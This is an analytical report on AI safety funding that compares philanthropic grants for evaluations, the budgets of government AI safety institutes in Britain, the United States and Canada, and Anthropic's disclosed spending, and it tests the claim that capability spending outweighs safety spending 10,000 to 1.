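The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a smaller philanthropic fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with just over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from those four companies and from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and SFF's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. One of the fund's stated aims is to make independent, standardised evaluations possible.

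The fund's first round, in April 2024, supported research on models already in use. Its next call closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. Some of the money paid for benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum lists tests concerning bacterial threats and the biosecurity group SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. The Forum does not say what share of the fund went to evaluations. The fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down, so it added little or nothing to the 2026 total.

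Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025, or roughly $370,000 each. In 2026 it held three calls for proposals, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of multi-agent systems. The multi-agent call was run jointly with Google DeepMind and others, and offered up to $10 million in total. As of November 1, Manifund could find no announced winners from any of the three.

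The bulletin lists no 2026 call devoted to building benchmarks, but some calls overlap with testing. SFF is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another for security risks before release. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research, including red-teaming and models that recognise when someone is testing them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in September, seeks founders for new safety organisations and could give more than $200 million to a single one. Testing groups could apply, but the money isn't reserved for them.

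### How much goes to evaluations

The $25 million from the 2023 call equals about 15 percent of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. This is a rough comparison rather than a true share, because some of the grants may date from late 2023 and the call was only one source of evaluation money. One prominent testing group, ARC Evals (now METR), couldn't apply because the official in charge of the call was married to the head of the group's parent organisation.

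For 2026 the largest identifiable item is Epoch AI's $68 million, about 7 percent of an expected $1 billion. That money also pays for data work and research on the economics of AI, so the benchmarking part is smaller, but research groups such as Redwood also do some testing within larger projects. The fall from 15 to 7 percent is therefore not evidence that philanthropists lost interest in evaluations. These records support only a rough minimum of tens of millions of dollars since 2023.

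### Seven capability tests in a safety budget

Even when a grant clearly pays for a benchmark, it may be hard to say whether it counts as safety funding. The following seven grants pay for tests of research, software or office skills:

| Recipient | Amount | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research |
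| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research |
| Princeton (Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Stanford (Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Proposing ideas for machine learning research |
| Princeton (Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development |
| Carnegie Mellon | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants |
| Cambridge | $517,693 | Data science |
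| Total | $6,606,408 | |

Open Philanthropy listed all seven grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Six of the grant pages also mention the 2023 call. The Stanford grant's page does not, though the project fits the call's subject.

Under the funder's heading, all seven grants count as safety funding, for a total of $6.6 million. Under the 2025 call's list of dangerous capabilities, only the three tests of AI research count, because AI that can improve AI might advance faster than people can respond. Those three total $2.8 million, or 42 percent. If only tests of harmful behaviour count, the total is zero. Moving all seven grants from safety to capability widens the gap between the two by $13.2 million, because it subtracts $6.6 million from one side and adds it to the other.

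These seven make the problem look worse than it is across the whole call. Open Philanthropy's pages describe at least six more grants:

| Recipient | Amount | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research |
| Stanford (Liang) | $2,937,000 | Hacking |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Hacking |
| Boston University | $756,396 | Machine learning research |
| University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | Software engineering |
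| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research |

The 13 grants total $16.5 million, about two-thirds of the call's $25 million. Hacking and biology account for 48 percent of that total and AI research for 24 percent. The remaining 28 percent is for general science, software, data and office work, compared with 58 percent for the original seven grants. The other $8.5 million could move these shares in either direction.

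### Do these grants speed up AI?

The objection to counting such grants as safety work is that they may advance capabilities. A hard, realistic test of software engineering shows developers which training methods work, and a rising score can attract investors. The money may also pay for better agents directly. The 2023 call required applicants to run at least one agent on their benchmark, and Open Philanthropy accepted that some would improve agent designs in the process. One recipient, FutureHouse, exists to build AI systems that can do scientific research with little supervision.

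Before making the grants, Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 call, agreed in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023) that better measurement could bring superhuman AI sooner and that this would be harmful, other things being equal. But she expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. If powerful AI was close, good tests could convince sceptics, and governments and companies could tie precautions to what models could do.

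Cotra also worried about the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a risky step, the person who takes it is often the one who most overestimates its benefits. To check her judgement, she asked 47 experienced people working on catastrophic AI risk whether the plan would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

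This is good evidence that others shared Cotra's view. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and she began her invitation by saying she wanted to launch the call. At least two respondents, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, were her colleagues, and others worked in a field that depended heavily on her employer's money. All of this probably made people somewhat more favourable.

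Respondents also had to answer the survey question without considering opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the money or time could have achieved. One supporter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was about a 50 percent chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. So the survey can't show that a benchmark of accounting tasks was a better use of a safety budget than, say, alignment research.

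In the published answers, Oliver Habryka thought that small training runs costing less than about $1 million would be acceptable, but that a $5 million run to train advanced models on many game environments would be bad. All 13 grants are below $3 million and are described as tests, so they seem far from the run he objected to. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about general ones because they are more focused on safety and less useful for advancing AI overall, which is a reason to treat the hacking grants differently from the office-work grants.

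Nate Soares doubted the benefits because he thought that tests might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. A critic of the 2025 call made a related argument in the comments on *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, calling companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and denying that scores on tests like Cybench could guide any decision. The post's author replied that companies weren't the main audience, and that the tests gave governments useful but imperfect evidence, though governments would need harder tests.

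How the benchmarks were used is better evidence than anyone's prediction. The funder's examples of successful use are Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test skills that could be dangerous and which government testers ran on models before release. The funder mentions that testers had used other tasks privately, but gives no similar example for software or office work. FutureHouse, which produced LAB-Bench, is also the recipient that best illustrates the critics' complaint.

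The larger hope, that better tests would bring experts into agreement, had not been met by 2025. Coefficient Giving opened the second call by noting that experts still disagreed significantly about what AI would soon be able to do. Many of the grants were less than a year old by then, so it was early to judge them.

The harm is harder to measure. SWE-bench already existed when the 2023 call opened, and companies have strong commercial reasons to test programming skill, so another software benchmark probably did little to speed up progress. But those commercial reasons also weaken the case for the grant, since a test that companies would have built anyway adds little warning. The best remaining argument for the grant is that outsiders can check results on a public benchmark, while companies can keep their own tests private.

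Publishing a realistic benchmark has its own risk, because developers can also use it to train agents. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but expected that the quickest way to improve agents would be to train them directly in complicated environments, which would make them hard to audit. The 2025 call took some account of this risk by asking applicants to keep some test questions private and inviting guidance on how to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming targets for developers.

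On this evidence, there is a strong case for counting the hacking grants as safety funding and a reasonable case for counting the tests of AI research. The case for counting the office and software benchmarks rests mostly on the funder's purpose. Although a donor's purpose is a fair basis for recording where the money came from, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to count the money as capability or safety funding in the ratio.

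### Why a call is not a record of spending

A call for proposals shows what a funder hopes to support before it has approved any grants. Applicants to the 2025 call first submitted a short expression of interest, then a full proposal if the funder liked the idea, and the grant investigation began only after that. The range of $200,000 to $5 million per grant is almost no help in estimating the total, since twenty grants could cost anywhere from $4 million to $100 million.

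The two calls of 2023 opened together, but one led to more than twelve times as much funding as the other. Budgets stated in advance are more informative, though still uncertain. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on its other large call of 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. SFF estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, then recommended $63 million. By contrast, Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

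Approved funding also may not have been paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. SFF withdrew one of its recommendations days after publishing it.

Counting calls for proposals can also understate spending. When the 2025 evaluations call closed that April, Open Philanthropy told people with suitable projects to apply to its general call on AI governance, so later grants for evaluations may not carry the original call's name. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. In 2026, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute.

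## Budgets of government AI safety institutes

Governments, like philanthropists, often announce money for AI safety well before they spend it. Public money is easiest to trace when it goes to safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models or support research on their safety. The table below covers the British, American and Canadian institutes. It isn't a world ranking, because Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union have comparable bodies.

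| Country | Amount | Period | Stage | Per year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m | 2025/26 | Allocated | 89 |
| United Kingdom | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | 81 |
| United Kingdom | £120m extra | | Announced in October 2026 | |
| United States | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Approved by Congress | Up to 10 |
| United States | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Requested by the president | 27 |
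| United States | $120m | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in a House bill | 20 |
| Canada | C$50m | Five years from 2024-25 | Announced | 7.4 |

None of these rows shows money an institute has spent. The dollar figures for Britain use the October 2026 exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million.

### The British and American figures

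The first two British figures come from the science department's research plans of October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The AI Security Institute's budget was due to fall from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and stay there through 2029/30. The department described this as enough to maintain current operations, but with inflation of 2 percent a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6 percent less than the first. The department's total research budget, £58.5 billion over the four years, was due to grow faster than inflation. The institute's share of that total is £240 million, or about 0.4 percent.

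A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million. The institute's entry gives no spending period, so its yearly budget can't be reliably calculated. If the institute spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it spent the money in one year, its budget would triple that year and then return to £60 million.

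American figures need more care because they come from different stages of the budget process. The president requests money, Congress may pass a law authorising an agency to receive up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriations law provides it. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, lawmakers set aside "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, also sets a minimum of $55 million for AI work at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

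For 2027, NIST asked for another $16 million on top of an existing $11 million, or $27 million in all. But two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the same request at $28 million. The discrepancy probably comes from using two starting points:

1. The request would raise NIST's whole AI budget to $73.0 million.
2. That is $17.0 million more than the $56.0 million approved for 2026.
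3. NIST's budget document instead starts from an adjusted base of $56.9 million for 2027, so the increase is only $16.1 million.
4. Adding $17 million to the centre's $11 million gives $28 million, and adding $16 million gives $27 million.

The third American figure is the $20 million a year for six years that a bill would authorise, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because he thought it was too early to know the right amount. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide less.

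### From Canada's headline to a yearly sum

Canada's figure looks larger than the American one until it is divided by the number of years:

1. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute an initial budget of C$50 million over five years.
2. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* dates the five years from 2024-25.
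3. Dividing C$50 million by five gives C$10 million a year.
4. DataGuidance's *Canada* valued the C$50 million at about US$37 million in April 2024, so C$10 million was worth about US$7.4 million.

Using yearly sums changes the order of the three countries:

| Country | Headline ($m) | Rank | Per year ($m) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2026/27 to 2029/30) | 322 | 1 | 81 | 1 |
| Canada (five years) | 37 | 2 | 7.4 | 3 |
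| United States (fiscal 2026) | up to 10 | 3 | up to 10 | 2 |

Canada's institute has almost four times as much headline funding as the American one, but about a quarter less per year, assuming the American centre gets its full $10 million. Britain's lead over the United States also shrinks, from 32 to 1 in headline funding to 8 to 1 per year. Citing the House bill's six-year total of $120 million would make American funding look more than three times as large as Canada's headline figure, but Congress hasn't approved any of that money.

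Dividing by five also assumes that Canada spends the money evenly. The government launched the institute on November 12, 2024, more than seven months into the first of the five financial years. It probably spent less than C$10 million that year, which would leave more for later years.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the American centre are easy to confuse in a search because both have used the abbreviation CAISI. The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

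### Approved money and spent money

Even an approved budget can differ a lot from spending in the same year. NIST publishes both the money that Congress approved for its AI work and its obligations, meaning the amounts it has legally committed through salaries, contracts and grants. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just the testing centre:

| Fiscal year | Approved ($m) | Obligations ($m) |
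|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 51.0 | 38.2 |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 70.0 (expected) |
| Both years | 107.0 | 108.2 |

In 2025 NIST obligated 75 percent of what Congress had approved. It expected to obligate 25 percent more than the approved amount in 2026, presumably because it carried over the unused money. The approved and obligated totals for the two years are almost the same, so the approved budgets are a fair guide to obligations over both years together but a poor one for either year alone.

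Slow hiring may explain part of the delay. NIST had approval for 81 AI positions in 2025 but employed the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. Its 2027 request allows for slow hiring again. It would create 34 new positions at the testing centre but pay for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year.

British budget figures have a similar weakness. DSIT warns that its plans may not match final spending, partly because it can move money between years or take it from programmes that are underspending.

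### How the institutes differ

The institutes have different jobs, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean more testing. Britain's institute tests the most powerful models before release, does its own research, helps develop technical standards and gives grants to outside researchers.

Canada's institute is mainly a research programme. Carters' *Federal Government Establishes Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute with $50M Budget* describes two streams. In one, researchers propose their own projects and get funding through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In the other, the government chooses the subjects.

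The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, so part of its budget pays for regulatory work that a research institute doesn't do, such as checking whether companies comply. An office with many lawyers could cost as much as a testing institute while running far fewer tests.

The American centre tests models and publishes guidance, but its stated purpose has moved away from safety. NIST says the extra $16 million would "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and American dominance of the market. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations intended to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

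Testing whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons would count as safety work under most definitions, but testing how well a Chinese model performs might not, even though the same staff could run both tests on the same computers. The centre's budget doesn't separate the two, so counting the full $27 million would probably overstate safety funding. Counting all $73 million of NIST's AI request would overstate it much more.

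Salaries and benefits account for about $5.1 million of the requested increase, or 32 percent. The rest would pay for research contracts, equipment, outside services and the like. Comparing staff numbers would therefore miss about two-thirds of the increase.

NIST expected the money to raise the number of published testing reports from four to eight in 2027, and from five to twelve by 2029. These targets are a rare attempt to connect a safety budget with results. But *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If that continues, the number of published reports won't show how many models the centre tests.

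### Counting one grant twice

Institutes that fund outside researchers create the same double-counting problem as philanthropists who regrant money. The UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, led by the AI Security Institute, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. Suppose a university receives £200,000 from the institute's budget and pays £50,000 of it to a partner:

| Record | Amount |
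|---|---|
| Institute's budget | £200,000 |
| University's research income | £200,000 |
| Partner's research income | £50,000 |
| Sum of the records | £450,000 |
| Money available for research | £200,000 |

Adding up the three records gives more than twice the real amount. A study can avoid this by counting the money when the government provides it or when the final recipient spends it, but not both.

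The error would be fairly small for Britain, since £5 million is about 8 percent of one year's planned budget. It could be larger for Canada, where one of the institute's two research streams runs through CIFAR, so adding CIFAR's safety programme to the institute's C$50 million would count that stream twice.

A government's announcements can also overlap. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) lists C$2 billion for AI computing, C$350 million for adoption and C$50 million for safety. These add up to the C$2.4 billion Canada announced for AI overall, so that total already includes the safety money.

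### Safety institutes and government promotion of AI

Comparing a safety institute's budget with the same government's spending on AI computing, research or adoption is a better test of that government's priorities than comparing it with the spending of private AI companies. Safety budgets look tiny next to company spending, but governments don't control how companies divide their money.

| Government | Safety institute | AI promotion | Ratio of promotion to safety |
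|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$2bn over five years for computing | 40 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | £240m over four years | £1.6bn over four years for AI research and development | 6.7 to 1 |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | $30m for researchers' computing and data | At least 3 to 1 |
| United States, fiscal 2027 | $27m requested | $1.2bn requested for AI and quantum work | 44 to 1 |

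The Canadian comparison is the simplest because both amounts come from the same budget, and McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* confirms that the computing money, like the safety institute's, covers five years. Computing gets C$400 million a year and the safety institute gets C$10 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. Adding the C$350 million for adoption would raise the ratio to 47 to 1 if that money covers the same period.

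Canada had a particular reason to spend heavily on computing, because it had the least publicly available computing infrastructure in the G7. Chips and data centres are also expensive, so the 40 to 1 ratio doesn't mean that Canada employs 40 people to promote AI for each person who studies its safety. The computing money is for researchers as well as companies, and some of those researchers may work on safety.

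The promotion figure for Britain is the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend directly on AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Some of this money may also support safety research, which would make the ratio of 6.7 to 1 too high. The ratio would fall to 4.4 to 1 if the institute spent all of its extra £120 million within the same four years.

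But the British calculation leaves out other forms of promotion. DSIT's 2025 to 2026 annual report says that the government backed a new Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. Including that sum would raise the ratio from 4.4 to 1 to 5.8 to 1, again assuming the sums cover the same period. The October 2026 package instead favoured safety, with £120 million for the safety institute, twice the £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

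The two American ratios differ mainly because they are based on different programmes. The $30 million is for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. Obernolte said it would help them develop "safe and trustworthy AI", so even this money isn't purely for capability.

The $1.2 billion is the White House's request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which is central to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up AI development and use AI for scientific discovery. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that both houses of Congress had rejected the request. The Senate's draft would instead provide up to about $468 million for Genesis work, 17 times the safety centre's request. That ratio compares a Senate draft with a presidential request,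 whereas the 44 to 1 ratio compares two requests but includes some quantum work.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Dividing that by the safety centre's $10 million gives a much larger ratio, 500 to 1. But Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, calls it a decade-long endeavour. If the agencies spread their $5 billion over ten years, the yearly ratio would be 50 to 1. Some of the money may also be existing research funding, relabelled. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

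In all of these comparisons, governments spend more on promotion than on their safety institutes, although the size of the difference depends on which programmes count as promotion. The sixfold difference between Canada and Britain isn't a measure of how much each cares about safety. To rank the countries, someone would have to apply one definition of promotion to each government's whole budget and include safety money spent outside the institutes.

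### What the budgets leave out

Some of the most valuable resources for testing may not appear in an institute's budget. If a company gives government testers free access to an unreleased model, the institute records no purchase. The salary of an employee on loan from another department appears in that department's accounts if it continues to pay it.

HM Treasury plans to spend £100 million on Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so a budget that counted only public money would leave out as much as two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute, and ETO's definition of safety research would probably exclude its work.

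Credits are hard to value. A company may price them at its normal rates, which are higher than its own costs, and a lab can't spend them on scientists or equipment. Adding £200 million in credits to £100 million in cash would probably overstate what the lab can do, but ignoring the credits would understate it.

Budgets for promoting AI omit similar contributions. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion to Genesis in computing, model access and other support, according to Wilkinson. Counting such contributions on only one side of the comparison would distort the ratio, so a fair count would include them on both sides or neither.

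Money also can't make up for a lack of authority or independence. In November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The bill in Congress would also cap how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it. Under the cap, a bigger budget might pay for more computing and outside contracts but still leave the centre with too few experts to test every important model.

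## Safety work inside AI companies and the ratio to capability spending

AI companies probably do a large part of all safety work, because they have the newest models and many of the people who know how to test them. For example, most of the evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found in system cards were internal. Outsiders know least about this part of safety work because companies seldom reveal what their safety teams cost, whereas philanthropists publish grants and governments publish budgets.

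Some companies may not know how much they spend on safety. A researcher can work on a coding model one month and a jailbreak defence the next, using the same chips. Screening customers' requests for dangerous content also takes computing power, which an accountant could reasonably record as a cost of serving customers. People also disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions is safety work.

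### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

In October 2026 Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its finances. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This duty does not require the company to spend a minimum amount on safety.

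Computing costs far more than staff, the other main expense. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). Staff cost $1.7 billion that quarter. None of these figures separates safety from other work, and accounting rules have a category for research and development but none for AI safety.

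Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Research computing therefore cost more than $4.5 billion in six months. This total includes safety experiments as well as capability research, so not all of it is capability spending.

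Larger technology companies' accounts are less useful for this purpose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports research spending for the whole business, including search, phones and self-driving cars, so even its total spending on AI research is hard to work out.

The best-known figure for safety's share of computing is the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023, but the pledge doesn't show how much computing the safety researchers received.

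Staff numbers can give a rough idea of cost. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) put the average cost at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.3 million a year. At that rate, a safety team of 300 people would cost about $385 million a year, excluding computing costs.

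However, $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion was stock-based pay, not cash. Dina explains that staff costs were lower than in the previous quarter because some stock options had fully vested. A change in a safety team's cost could therefore reflect the timing of stock awards rather than how much work the team did.

Lack of cash probably doesn't limit Anthropic's safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, though it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic uses the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, because it wants to look normal to investors. Some of those costs, such as the revenue a company loses when it delays a model to test it properly, would never appear in its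 accounts as safety spending.

### An estimate for the whole industry

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, offers an estimate of what the leading companies spend on safety. It gives these figures for 2025, here set beside the totals from grant records and institute budgets:

| Source of money | Wiki estimate ($m) | Grant records and budgets ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 400–700 | |
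| Philanthropists | 150–250 | 566 |
| Governments | 100–200 | About 100 for three institutes |
| Universities | 50–100 | |
| Total | 700–1,250 | |

According to a footnote, the wiki's estimates are based on published team sizes, companies' public reporting and grant databases, but the page doesn't show the calculation. Its estimate of philanthropic funding is less than half the total of Manifund's list for the same year. If Manifund's total and the institutes' budgets replaced the wiki's figures, companies would account for between a third and a half of all safety spending, rather than the roughly 56 percent implied by the wiki's table.

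The company estimate may also be too low, because it seems to include little spending on computing. The page estimates total pay for the world's safety researchers at $550 million to $1.3 billion, almost the same as its estimate of all safety spending. But Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on computing as on staff in the third quarter.

The page's figure for Anthropic, 5 to 8 percent allocated to safety, is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The page cites no source for it and doesn't specify what the percentage is of. If it referred to staff, 5 to 8 percent of 5,300 employees would be about 265 to 425 people, who would cost $340 million to $545 million a year at Kabir's average. That would be close to the page's 2025 estimate for all the leading companies together, so either the percentage is too high or the industry estimate is already well out of date.

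The wiki page projects that company safety spending will grow by 40 to 50 percent a year. One year's growth would bring it to between $560 million and $1.05 billion in 2026. The calculations below use this range because no other is available, but the true figure could easily be two or three times as large.

### What the companies publish

Another approach is to count what companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of items on three companies' websites:

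| Company | Type of item | Items | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blog posts | 59 | 2016–2025 | About 6 |
| Anthropic | Blog posts | 86 | 2021–2025 | About 17 |
| Google DeepMind | Papers in an index | 233 | From 2023 | About 78 |

Finke then estimated how safety's share changed at each company:

1. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, looked at each title and gave the probabilities that it was about safety, capabilities or something else.
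2. Finke rounded the safety probability up or down, so that each item counted as either safety or not safety.
3. For each company, Finke fitted a line that can bend at several points to the results over time, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

The study gives its results as a curve for each company. Safety's share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and seems to have risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023. But the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the study can't establish which company has the largest share.

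The OpenAI sample is especially small, at about six posts a year, so moving one post from "safety" to "not safety" changes that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The same change at Google DeepMind would shift the share by only about one point. Rounding the language model's probabilities also loses information. A title rated 45 percent likely to be about safety, 30 percent capabilities and 25 percent something else would count as not safety, even though safety was its most likely subject.

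The items aren't equivalent either. A company blogs about work it wants the public to notice, while an index of papers includes a lot of ordinary research. Finke thinks the index better reflects how researchers spend their time, and that OpenAI sets a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. The comparison changes again for conference papers, where the AI Safety Research Tracker found more safety papers with authors from Google DeepMind than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

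Readers found two more serious problems when Finke reposted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion site. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Until then, the apparent fall at Anthropic may partly reflect where the company publishes.

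Another commenter argued that published work can't answer the question, because companies rarely reveal how they improve their leading models. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the commenter replied that most never are. When capability research stays secret, safety's share of research looks larger than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look too small. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

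### Where 10,000 to 1 comes from

People who argue that safety is neglected often repeat that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI capability as on safety. The inputs behind this claim are more than $100 billion a year for AI and $250 million to $400 million for safety. They give a much smaller ratio:

- $100 billion ÷ $400 million = 250 to 1
- $100 billion ÷ $250 million = 400 to 1

The claimed ratio of 10,000 to 1 is therefore 25 to 40 times too high by the claim's own figures. Reaching it would require either safety spending of only $10 million or AI spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year.

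Could some other input rescue it? The table tries four, changing one side of the calculation each time:

| Input | Ratio | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m for the American safety institute, as the safety figure | At least 10,000 to 1 | Compares worldwide AI spending with one government office |
| $25m in grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks, as the safety figure | 4,000 to 1 | Covers one call by one funder |
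| About $800bn in computing contracts signed by Anthropic, as the AI figure | 2,000 to 3,200 to 1 | Treats future costs as one year's spending |
| $1.5tn, a possible value of Anthropic before its shares went on sale, as the AI figure | 3,750 to 6,000 to 1 | Treats the value of a company as spending |

Only the American institute's budget produces the right number, and that comparison is plainly unfair.

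A different defence of the 10,000 to 1 ratio is that most safety research doesn't address the real danger. Someone who thought that only 2.5 to 4 percent of the $250 million to $400 million did could count just $10 million as safety spending, which would give that ratio. A commenter on Finke's post went further and wrote that none of the companies is doing any safety work that could prevent human extinction, which would make the ratio infinite. These are judgements about the quality of research, and a ratio of dollars can't support them.

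### The ratio with newer figures

Both sides of the ratio have grown since people began repeating the claim. Philanthropists and the three institutes provided about $0.67 billion for safety in 2025. If philanthropists carry out all their plans, the figure for 2026 will be about $1.95 billion, although some of that money is for later years. Adding the estimate of company safety work gives a range of about $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion.

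Capability spending is less certain. The old figure of $100 billion is surely too low for data centres in 2026, since Anthropic alone spent almost $19 billion on computing in nine months. The table below uses $100 billion as a minimum and an assumed $500 billion to show how the ratio changes.

Research spending by companies also takes some guesswork:

1. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026.
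2. If the fourth quarter costs the same as the third, the total for the year will be about $28.7 billion.
3. If half of that is for research, research computing will cost about $14 billion.
4. If the industry does five times as much research computing as Anthropic, the total will be about $70 billion.

The 50% share in step 3 is cautious, because research made up most of the first-half bill. The multiple in step 4 is only a guess at the size of the industry. The total leaves out researchers' pay, because Anthropic's staff costs cover everyone from scientists to salespeople.

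The summary of a companion page to *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 people worldwide can contribute to the most advanced AI research. The main page estimates that there are about 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers, but another companion page gives only 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025. Olson's comparison to a single transatlantic flight would imply a few hundred.

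| Capability side | Ratio without company safety work | Ratio with company safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, at $100bn | 51–149 to 1 | 33–81 to 1 |
| Data centres, at $500bn | 256–746 to 1 | 167–407 to 1 |
| Company research computing, at $70bn | 36–104 to 1 | 23–57 to 1 |
| Researchers, at 5,000 to 10,000 people | | 1.4–9 to 1 |

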